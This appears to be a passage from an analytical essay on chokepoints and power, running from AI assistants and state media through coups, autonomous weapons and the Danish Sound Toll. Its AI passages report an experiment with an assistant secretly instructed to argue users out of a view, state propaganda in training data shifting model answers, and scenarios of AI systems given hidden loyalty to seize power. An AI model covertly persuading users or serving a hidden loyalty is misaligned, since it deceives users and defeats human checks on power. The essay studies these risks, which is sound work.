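In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

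Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which shifted their opinions by 0.36. In a vote among the participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points.

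Four in ten people in the secretly targeted group never saw the assistant mention basic income, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did usually saw only a passing remark. Users of the secretly persuasive version were also somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change voters' minds through its assistant, but it doesn't rule out other forms of influence. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked the participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a slanted view and others a balanced one. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Users may be much easier to influence on subjects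 they raise themselves.

None of these experiments tested an assistant that kept quiet about an event, either. Montesinos paid largely for silence. When the television channels ignored an opposition candidate's press conference, he boasted, "It never existed." Chinese censors removed posts to stop people from gathering, without needing to change anyone's opinion of the government. An assistant that declined to say where a protest was could have the same effect.

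### A lever for governments

In June 2026 the technology writer Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint* that central platforms give governments a way to control speech. Companies build a platform that people find hard to leave, then use that difficulty to extract more from them. Politicians then discover that they can pressure the company instead of millions of users. Masnick calls this "despotification". He contrasts a Cairo protester's sign praising Facebook in 2011 with Mark Zuckerberg's place of honour at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025.

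His longer essay in The UnPopulist, *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control*, explains how the platforms took on this role. The early internet gave people more material than they could sort through, and central platforms succeeded by choosing what to show them. AI assistants go further by reading the material and writing the answer.

Masnick's contrast shows that Facebook's relationship with power changed, but not that centralisation caused the change. China is also a difficult case for his argument. King and colleagues describe its social media in 2011 as scattered across hundreds of sites, although one company, Sina, hosted 59 per cent of the posts they collected. The government could still censor the small sites because it could fine them or shut them down. Many platforms protect speech only if some of them are beyond the government's reach. But the scattering probably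 made censorship more laborious, since each site had to employ its own censors.

The argument also applies less well to assistants than to social networks. Someone who leaves Facebook leaves friends behind, but a person can change assistants without anyone else having to move. A summary of preferences like the one Velez and colleagues requested can make switching easier. Users can therefore move to another assistant if theirs becomes obviously slanted.

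Competition should also make secret control harder. As in Peru, someone who wanted to hide a fact would have to control every widely used assistant, because a single assistant outside their control could reveal it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions and see when its answers change. Such audits would work best against new and deliberate slants, and would be less useful if all the assistants had learned the same slant from the same texts.

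### What the models have read

A government can influence an assistant without any power over the company that makes it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched a large public collection of training text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

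To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers trained an open-weight model further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Results from commercial models were consistent with this. Human judges compared those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75 per cent of cases.

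Waight and colleagues also tested models in the main languages of 37 countries and found that answers favoured a country's government more when its press was less free. This is only a correlation, since languages and countries differ in many other ways, but the training experiment makes it more plausible that state media is part of the cause. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the main tests on newer models. Every one still gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, so switching between these models would not have removed the difference.

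Readers may not recognise this as propaganda. Someone reading a state newspaper can see who published it, but the models "separate the message from the messenger", as co-author Brandon Stewart observes in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million state media articles in public collections of AI training data, but in 2025 these accounted for only 0.19 per cent of the English pages. Among English state media pages, the proportion from outlets whose governments control their content rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent increase probably came from independent public broadcasters protecting their work from AI companies by blocking the software that collects web pages.

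Assistants also search for documents while responding, which gives governments a quicker way to influence their answers. When Li and colleagues supplied models with one country's state media on a territorial dispute, the models' answers shifted towards that country's claims. Articles in English, written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

State media is far more prominent in some smaller languages. It makes up 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages that Li and colleagues examined and 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages. In each language, more than half of that state media comes from state-controlled outlets. A Uyghur speaker could ask several competing assistants the same question and get answers that all drew on the same few sources.

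## How has the control of force shifted, and what would autonomous weapons change?

A ruler who can't control what people hear may still force them to obey. But armies are made up of people, who can refuse orders. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluks, the slave soldiers who guarded him, as men with opinions of their own.

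### Andreski's ratio

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that a state uses for war. He argued that a higher ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers need the willing help of more people and those people are better able to press their demands. Rulers who can easily suppress unrest have less need to make concessions.

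Suppose a kingdom of a million people can defend itself with 5,000 armoured horsemen. With households of five, at most 25,000 people belong to a soldier's household, and the ruler can reward them all at the expense of the other 975,000. If new weapons mean the kingdom needs 100,000 infantry instead, up to half the population belongs to a soldier's household. The ruler can no longer favour soldiers' families without favouring a large part of the country.

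Aristotle had seen a similar pattern in Greek cities. He associated cavalry with narrow oligarchies, heavy infantry with somewhat broader ones, and light troops and navies with democracy.

### Horsemen, pikemen and the stirrup

The historian Lynn White made the best-known argument about mounted elites in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He argued that the stirrup, which reached the Franks in the early eighth century, let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike with the weight of the horse behind it. One horseman's equipment cost about as much as twenty oxen. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel therefore seized church land and gave it to men who would serve on horseback, which created a feudal class.

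Critics attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton objected in 1963 that he had inferred a social revolution from very thin evidence. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Charles's armies relied mainly on infantry and sieges, and that few warriors' graves of the period contain stirrups. Fighting with the lance under the arm seems to have become standard only around 1100, long after the land grants. White conceded that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups without developing the same kind of society.

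Andreski's argument depends on cavalry being scarce, but not on the stirrup, since horses and armour were expensive anyway. Among the Mongols, however, most men could ride and shoot, so an army of horsemen could include a large part of the population.

The return of infantry did not reliably lead to democracy. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, repeats a standard story in which gunpowder weapons shifted power from knights to the mass of the people. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and guns had clearly ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Some Swiss cantons did combine infantry with self-government, but most of Europe's musket armies served kings for another three centuries.

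Another commenter suggested revising the theory to say that fighting wins many rights for a large class of skilled soldiers who can organise, but few for interchangeable peasants with little training. The commenter's example was Athens's heavy infantry, though someone else credited its skilled rowers, who were poorer. This version fits the cases better than a simple count of soldiers, because a ruler can ignore soldiers who are easy to replace, just as one who needs only five of 99 soldiers can ignore any one of them. But it is harder to disprove, because one can always decide afterwards which soldiers were skilled.

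### Conscription and the vote

Around 1900, Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and its parliament first approved giving nearly all men the vote in 1907. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to almost all men, and many women, in 1918.

Other cases don't fit this link between military service and the vote. Prussia made military service universal in 1814 but kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The national government needed soldiers, but the states controlled who could vote, so military service gave Black citizens little local leverage.

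The strongest quantitative evidence concerns taxes rather than votes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich much more heavily when they mobilised for mass warfare. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs far less. Extending the vote had much less effect on these taxes than mobilisation.

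This supports Andreski's idea that mass armies win concessions for ordinary people, but it doesn't show that soldiers won them by threatening to withhold their service. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the taxes to a sense of fairness: if the state conscripts the poor, it should also conscript wealth. Much of the evidence also comes from the two world wars, when governments badly needed revenue.

Technology began reducing the need for soldiers well before modern AI. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 per cent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 per cent.

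### Why soldiers wait for one another

A small army can still refuse an order, and this matters most during a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game rather than a battle or an election. Most officers want to avoid fighting fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so they try to do what they expect the others to do.

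Suppose a colonel gains 10 if he joins a coup that succeeds and loses 50 if he joins one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses 20 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. When he thinks the chance of success is p, joining is better if

10p − 50(1 − p) > −20p,

which means that p must be above 0.625. A colonel who dislikes the government but thinks the coup has an even chance will stay loyal, while one who likes the government but thinks it is doomed will join the plotters.

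Singh concludes that coup plotters need to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. This is why they so often seize a broadcasting station, even though it may have no military value. In his data on coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, those led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those from the lowest ranks less than a third. Generals can summon other commanders and issue orders through normal channels, whereas sergeants must find another way to appear in control. The data can't prove that expectations cause the difference, because generals also command more troops and may choose better moments. The evidence for what officers were thinking comes largely from Singh's interviews about coups in Ghana.

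The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that high rank is not enough to seize power. Its leaders included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, sent tanks into Moscow and controlled state television. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for resistance. The evening news showed this, along with the plotters' press conference, where the hands of their nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, were shaking.

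Some tank crews switched sides to defend the parliament. The plotters still had enough firepower to take the building, but commanders told to prepare an assault stalled, and members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to take part. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. The assault never took place, and on the third day the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow.

Refusals also help protest movements. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. But Singh's argument implies that soldiers also defect because they expect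 a campaign to win, so some of these defections were probably a result of the campaign's success.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems could do all of those jobs, and their designers made them loyal to one person, that person could seize power without other people's support and later replace any human supporters.

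Davidson and his co-authors are concerned about three developments. A head of state or military leader could openly build an AI workforce that puts his orders first. Someone inside an AI company could give systems a hidden loyalty before the government adopts them. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons. All three require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to put AI systems in important positions.

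The first does not require anyone to plan a coup at the outset. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival state buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots' designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and this becomes a problem only when the head of state gives an illegal order.

Partial automation of an army would be enough for this to matter. Suppose a coup needs six of an army's ten units. If all ten consist of people, the plotters must persuade six commanders that the others will join. If three units are machines under the plotters' control, they need only three of the other seven, and each of those commanders has more reason to expect success. If six units are machines under their control, the coup no longer depends on what the human commanders expect.

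By the same arithmetic, autonomous weapons can also protect a government. If five of the ten units were machines that reliably refused illegal orders, no coup could win over six units. Unlike soldiers, the machines would not be afraid of backing the losing side. Forethought expects pressure to build systems that obey the law and doesn't think loyalty to a leader is inevitable, but it worries that leaders have both a motive and the authority to push for exceptions.

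Rulers have tried to escape dependence on their own people before, usually by recruiting outsiders. Egypt's Mamluks came from abroad as slaves and owed their position to the sultan, which should have made them loyal. In 1250 they killed the sultan and took over the country. Whether autonomous weapons would be safer for a ruler depends on whether they would obey him, rather than obeying whoever built them or pursuing goals of their own.

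### How many people do armed machines still need?

Weapons that can fire without a specific human decision have existed for decades. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from about 1990, can search an area for radar signals and attack the source. Both are designed for a narrow class of target. American policy doesn't ban weapons that can attack a wider range of targets, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

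In Ukraine, a person has usually chosen the target and flown a small drone most of the way, although software on some models can steer the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the connection. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its remotely operated drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present.

AI has gone further in the work before an attack. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) cites a BBC report that the American military used Claude to sort satellite and drone images and help identify possible targets, including during its 2026 operations against Iran. The military maintains that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Even so, software that does the work of many analysts leaves fewer people who know enough about an operation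 to object to it.

An unmanned weapon can need a large staff. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. Cheap drones need far fewer people each, but they don't last long, so factories and supply lines must keep replacing them. Better software will reduce the need for pilots and analysts first. Mechanics, drivers and factory workers will be harder to replace until robots can do their jobs.

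### A supplier tries to set terms

The American military's use of Claude led to the first major public dispute over whether an AI company can limit how a state uses force. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

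That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI made possible.

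The department's spokesman said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The immediate dispute was therefore about who should decide on such uses. The department's research chief, Emil Michael, later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The department regarded this as giving a private company a role in military operations.

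On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

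Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

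Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her that month. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a fair chance to respond first, and had exceeded its powers under one of the laws. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that once the department was running a model, Anthropic could not access, change or shut it down, or see what users asked it. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

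But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. It had refused to suspend the designation in April, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

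Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain but could not enforce the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The case was still open in November.

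Meanwhile, the department missed its end-of-August target for replacing Claude because Claude was built into so many systems, and it expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). By early October it had stopped using Claude. The chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven data platform had included Claude, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

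Anthropic's position was a weak chokepoint. The department valued Claude and needed about seven months to remove it, but the department had other suppliers, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms. The company might have had more leverage if its competitors had insisted on the same two limits. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept supplying the department.

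A supplier with a much better model would have a stronger position, because it is hard to boycott capabilities that nobody else can offer. In April, while the administration was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

It isn't obvious that the public should want suppliers to have this leverage. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But thousands of soldiers can each refuse an order they think is wrong, and if software replaces them, its maker may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Moving that check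 from soldiers to suppliers would concentrate power even if every supplier used it well.

### Can machines hold a country?

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that robot soldiers might follow orders that people would refuse, and that governments could come to rely more on automated infrastructure than on taxes from workers. Governments could then ignore mass protests. Replies to the paper raise the main objections to the idea that machines could replace human consent.

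One commenter argues that occupying territory is harder than winning a battle because an occupier needs the population's cooperation. Getting it has required large numbers of riflemen and police as well as some legitimacy, and the commenter says a hostile population can sabotage mines and factories faster than robots can guard them. Another replies that a ruler with enough robots would need only the resources to build more robots, not the population's cooperation. The first concedes that this could work if the ruler were willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby, and a third thinks the disagreement depends mainly on whether a ruler would be willing to do so.

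The objection is strong when a ruler wants a working modern economy, because terrified or absent people don't run one. It weakens as machines take over production. Even then, most rulers would presumably prefer obedient subjects to empty land, so the threat of resistance would still give people some leverage. But surveillance and automated police might make resistance much rarer than it was during the occupations of Iraq and Afghanistan.

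A state may also be able to win a war without occupying territory. One participant argues that in recent wars Russia and Israel wanted mainly to destroy their opponents' ability to fight. Another answers that bombing can limit what a government does abroad but rarely changes who governs. The second point matters more for domestic power, because a ruler who wants to control his own country can't withdraw from it.

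A commenter asks whether the dominant military unit will be a young engineer with a cheap drone or an executive with a frontier model that cost billions. If it is the engineer, states will need the loyalty of a large class of skilled people, much as Athens needed its rowers. Ukraine's use of cheap drones against a larger army supports the first possibility. However, Ukraine is a state with factories, foreign money and Starlink, so its success doesn't show that a protest movement or a village could do the same. Small drones that fly themselves would also need fewer engineers, whichever side used them.

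The essay's title makes too strong a claim about the past. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most other rich democracies later ended or suspended it, yet their citizens kept the vote. Those citizens still supplied the taxes and labour their governments needed, and the smaller armies still consisted of people who could refuse to fire on their fellow citizens.

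## Do chokepoints decide who rules, or do rulers acquire chokepoints?

If citizens can keep the vote after their government stops needing mass armies, control of one resource does not determine who rules. People may even win power first and then use it to take over what others need.

King Erik of Denmark already ruled both shores of the Sound, the strait that links the Baltic to the North Sea, when he began charging passing ships a toll there in 1429. He also ruled Norway and Sweden. *Øresundstolden på Christian 4.’s tid* (Hvidegaard, 2000) lists the towns and castles that he had founded, acquired or strengthened along the strait in the years before. He needed that much power to make foreign ships stop and pay.

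Sweden later acquired its own chokepoints by war. It captured Riga in 1621 and the rest of Livonia by 1626, and a truce in 1629 let it collect duties at several Baltic ports. In 1634 these duties raised 814,000 rigsdaler, 31 per cent more than Denmark's toll raised in 1639, the toll's best year of the period. Sweden lost the right to collect the duties in 1635, the year after a heavy defeat in Germany. The duties had supplied about 30 per cent of its ordinary revenue and presumably paid for more soldiers, so military power and control of the ports probably reinforced each other.

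### Telling cause from effect

The history of a single ruler rarely shows whether control of a chokepoint led to power or resulted from it, because castles, armies and tolls tend to grow together. Better evidence comes from cases where something outside the holder's control changes the chokepoint and researchers can see what happens next. Congolese armed groups did not cause changes in the world price of coltan, and no ruler in ancient Iraq made the river change course, so the power that followed these changes cannot have caused them.

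Chile's secret ballot is weaker evidence in this respect, because politicians chose to introduce it. But a rival explanation would need another change that happened at the same time and mattered most where landlords had the most control over their workers.

These studies give stronger evidence for the order of events than for their causes. In Iraq, for example, the new states could have come from either cooperation or coercion. The studies also concern villages, districts and small early states, and none shows that a chokepoint decided who governed a large country.

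### Holders who stayed weak

Suppose that half of all states hold a chokepoint, that 20 states become great powers, and that the two are unrelated. A historian who studied only the great powers would still find that about ten of them held a chokepoint, and could argue convincingly that it explained their power. Testing whether chokepoints matter also requires counting the holders that stayed weak and the powerful states that held none. Mayshar and colleagues' work on cereals comes closest to doing this, since it includes many societies without rulers.

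Many holders of chokepoints are weak. Panama has run its canal since the end of 1999, but a treaty obliges it to let ships of all nations through, and nobody considers it a great power. The dukes of Guelders held the Rhine's most important toll station until a neighbour took it from them. Anthropic could refuse to change its terms for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could replace it.

The Sound Toll is a better test because Denmark collected it for more than four centuries and kept careful accounts. Sound Toll Registers Online, a database of these accounts, covers 1.8 million passages between 1497 and 1857. Skippers had few other ways into the Baltic. The Great Belt was harder to navigate and carried the same toll, and the Little Belt was too winding for most foreign ships.

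| Period | Sound Toll per year, in rigsdaler | Share of state income |
|---|---|---|
| 1567–87 | about 100,000 | about 44% |
| 1602 | 142,000 | about 35% |
| 1642 | 408,000 | 24% |
| 1780s | about 500,000 | about 8% |
| 1850s | about 2.5 million | about 10% |

The first three rows use Hvidegaard's figures, and the last two are from Gøbel's (2010) *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857*. The shares are a better guide than the amounts because the value of the rigsdaler changed.

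Denmark's council of nobles had a say over taxes, but the king could spend the money from the toll as he liked. Frederik II spent 433,000 rigsdaler on Kronborg, the castle that guarded the strait. His son Christian IV built up a huge personal fortune and could pursue policies that the council would not have paid for.

The toll gave him much less power over other states. For most goods it was only about 2 per cent of the cargo's value, and the duty on salt, herring, wheat, rye and bar iron was the same in 1643 as in 1572. He also depended heavily on the Dutch, whose ships paid 80 per cent of the cargo duty in 1635, so he could not afford to drive them away.

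In 1638 Christian began to charge much more, and annual revenue rose from 229,000 rigsdaler in 1637 to 621,000 in 1639. The duty on 50 kilograms of saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, went from 1 rigsdaler to 14, when that quantity sold for 16 to 25. The Dutch pointed out that they could buy saltpetre in the East Indies, Morocco and Arkhangelsk instead. In 1640 they formed an alliance with Sweden, and within about a year Christian had cut his rates.

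Meincke and Smith (2025), in *Trade and Taxation*, estimate that overtaxing ships probably reduced the toll's later revenue. The estimate is shaky because the accounts don't record cargo values, so Meincke and Smith had to use the number of ships as a stand-in for the tax rate. The diplomatic damage is clearer. They cite historian Paul Lockhart's view that Denmark had no significant ally left by 1643.

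Sweden attacked that year and had occupied Jutland by January 1644. In the peace of 1645, Denmark gave up two Baltic islands and two Norwegian provinces, and the province of Halland for thirty years. The Dutch used Denmark's weakness to negotiate a cut of nearly half in their cargo duties. From 1645 to 1649, the toll raised an average of only 125,000 rigsdaler a year.

Hvidegaard doubts that the toll was the main cause of these losses, though historians have often blamed it. Sweden's chancellor had wanted to attack Denmark for years, including when the toll was low, and only three of his ten stated reasons for war concerned the Sound. The toll may even have helped Denmark survive. The Dutch wanted to pay less, but they did not want Sweden to control the strait and charge the same rates as at its other ports.

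### What would count against the claim?

If "chokepoint" can mean whatever the winner turned out to have, no case can count against the claim that chokepoints are the basis of power. Denmark's defeat could be explained by calling Sweden's army the real chokepoint. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed despite having tanks and state television, and that could be explained by calling the loyalty of the troops the real chokepoint.

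The remedy is to check the five conditions for a chokepoint before looking at who won. The easiest condition to abuse is that the holder can defend the position, because after any defeat one can say that the holder could not. But an observer in 1643 could have found that Sweden's navy was over 40 per cent larger than Denmark's by tonnage.

The claim can be tested because its conditions are fixed in advance. It would be wrong if holders who met all five conditions got their way no more often than similar people who met none. It would also be doubtful if a holder's power usually survived the arrival of a good substitute, or if taking away the means of refusal made no difference. Chile's landlords lost their workers' votes after the ballot became secret, as the claim predicts.

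The broader claim that chokepoints decide who rules requires stronger evidence. Researchers would need to find chokepoints that changed hands for reasons unrelated to politics, and show that governments then changed more often than they otherwise do. Price shocks and river movements come close to providing such cases for small groups, but for modern states, researchers have mostly had to rely on narrative accounts.

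### Custom and belief

Denmark lost the eastern shore of the Sound to Sweden in 1658 but kept collecting the toll for another 199 years. Leon Jespersen discusses this in "God alone knows why they still paid up", a chapter in *The Sound Toll at Elsinore*.

Legitimacy is one possible answer. People may obey a ruler because they think he has the right to command, whatever he can withhold from them. By 1658 the toll was more than two centuries old, and several states had recognised it in treaties. Europeans were used to paying tolls on rivers and roads. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued in 1625 that peaceful ships had a right to pass through such waters, but that a state could charge them a moderate fee if it lit and marked the route.

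Even skippers who thought the toll was robbery might also have had practical reasons to pay. Denmark still had a fleet and the guns of Kronborg to use against ships that refused, the toll was low, at 1 or 2 per cent, and the trading nations were too divided to resist together. In the early years, Lübeck had been willing to pay in the hope that the king would close the strait to its Dutch rivals.

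The way the toll ended is better evidence for legitimacy. By the nineteenth century, ships often lost a day or two at Elsinore while officials processed their papers. From the 1830s the United States, with support from Britain and Prussia, complained that the toll was unreasonable and out of date. Denmark could not have fought them all, yet these countries did not just stop paying. At a conference in Copenhagen in 1856, the seafaring nations agreed to pay Denmark 33.5 million rigsdaler, about 13 years' revenue, and the toll ended on 1 April 1857. The payment was cheaper than a war, but it is hard to explain unless those nations accepted that Denmark was giving up something it had a right to.

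Belief in a leader's legitimacy probably also mattered in Moscow in 1991. Russians had elected Boris Yeltsin president only two months before the coup, while the plotters had no comparable claim to govern. This fits Singh's account of coups and a theory of legitimacy equally well, because soldiers who think a leader is legitimate will also expect other soldiers to support him.

### Organisation

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that large groups always end up under the control of a few. He thought that large groups need officials and a hierarchy to coordinate their members, and that the people at the top then gain power over the rest. On this view, a well-organised minority can dominate a much larger population without controlling anything scarce.

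Organisation is hard to separate from chokepoints in practice, because a party's leaders usually control its money and its newspaper. But the two explanations imply different remedies. Members who depend on their leaders for news can start a second newspaper, but that won't help much if the real problem is that ten thousand people can't make decisions together.

### Power without a bottleneck

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, offers a mathematical explanation for Michels's law that needs neither a hierarchy nor a bottleneck. In the model, N family lines compete in every generation for a prize worth 1, such as public money or a favourable law. Each inherits a stock of power, which could be weapons, connections or the ability to lobby. The stock shrinks unless the heirs add to it, adding to it faster costs disproportionately more, and nobody can hold more than a fixed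 maximum. A family with power x wins with probability

e^(λx) ÷ (the sum of e^(λx) over all families),

where λ measures how much the outcome depends on power rather than luck. Even a family with no power has a small chance.

If a family's chance of winning is p, more power raises that chance at the rate λp(1 − p). This gain is largest when p is one half and small when the family is almost certain to win or lose. The family adds to its power if the gain exceeds the marginal cost of maintaining its stock of power, and otherwise lets the stock shrink. Suppose λ is 4 and this marginal cost is 0.3.

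| Situation | Each family's chance | Gain from more power | What the family does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | 0.33 | 0.89 | Builds up power |
| One leader | 0.90 | 0.36 | Builds up power |
| The leader's two rivals | 0.05 | 0.19 | Lets it run down |
| Twelve equals | 0.083 | 0.31 | Builds up power |
| Thirteen equals | 0.077 | 0.28 | Lets it run down |

Three equally powerful families keep pace with one another. If one starts far enough ahead, its rivals give up and eventually lose all their power. This happens even if the leader has no other advantage, such as being able to gain power with less effort.

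Equality among powerful families also breaks down when there are too many of them. It lasts only while λ(N − 1)/N² is greater than the cost of power, and that expression shrinks towards zero as N grows. Dictatorships and small oligarchies can survive in a society of any size if power is effective enough to be worth its cost. Papazyan concludes that power in large societies inevitably concentrates unless someone intervenes from outside.

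The model's conditions don't quite support this, because they also allow a large society to remain stable with nobody holding power, provided that even the first unit of power costs something. One family among thousands gains almost nothing by starting to accumulate power, so someone has to begin with a large lead to end this equality, and a chokepoint is one way to get that lead. Papazyan also notes that equality can survive if families are extremely patient, or if the prize grows fast enough with the population. The model leaves out coalitions, so weaker families cannot combine against a leader.

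The model therefore shows that power can concentrate without a bottleneck, but not how often this has happened. Evidence from cases where a good substitute appeared could help separate the two explanations, because a substitute should weaken a leader whose power comes from a chokepoint but make little difference to one whose power comes from a long lead in repeated contests.

### How strong is each link?

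The best-supported link is between holding a chokepoint and getting money or obedience from the people who depend on it. Votes in Chile, taxes in eastern Congo and bribes in Aceh all changed soon after the holder's position did. This evidence is local, but it comes from very different settings and would have looked different if there were no link.

Grain plausibly helped early states to form, though rulers may have protected the harvest as well as seizing it. Income from a chokepoint also plausibly frees a ruler from depending on the people who would otherwise have to approve taxes. The Sound Toll did this for Christian IV, but one king is weak evidence for a general pattern, and he still needed the council's cooperation when his wars became too expensive.

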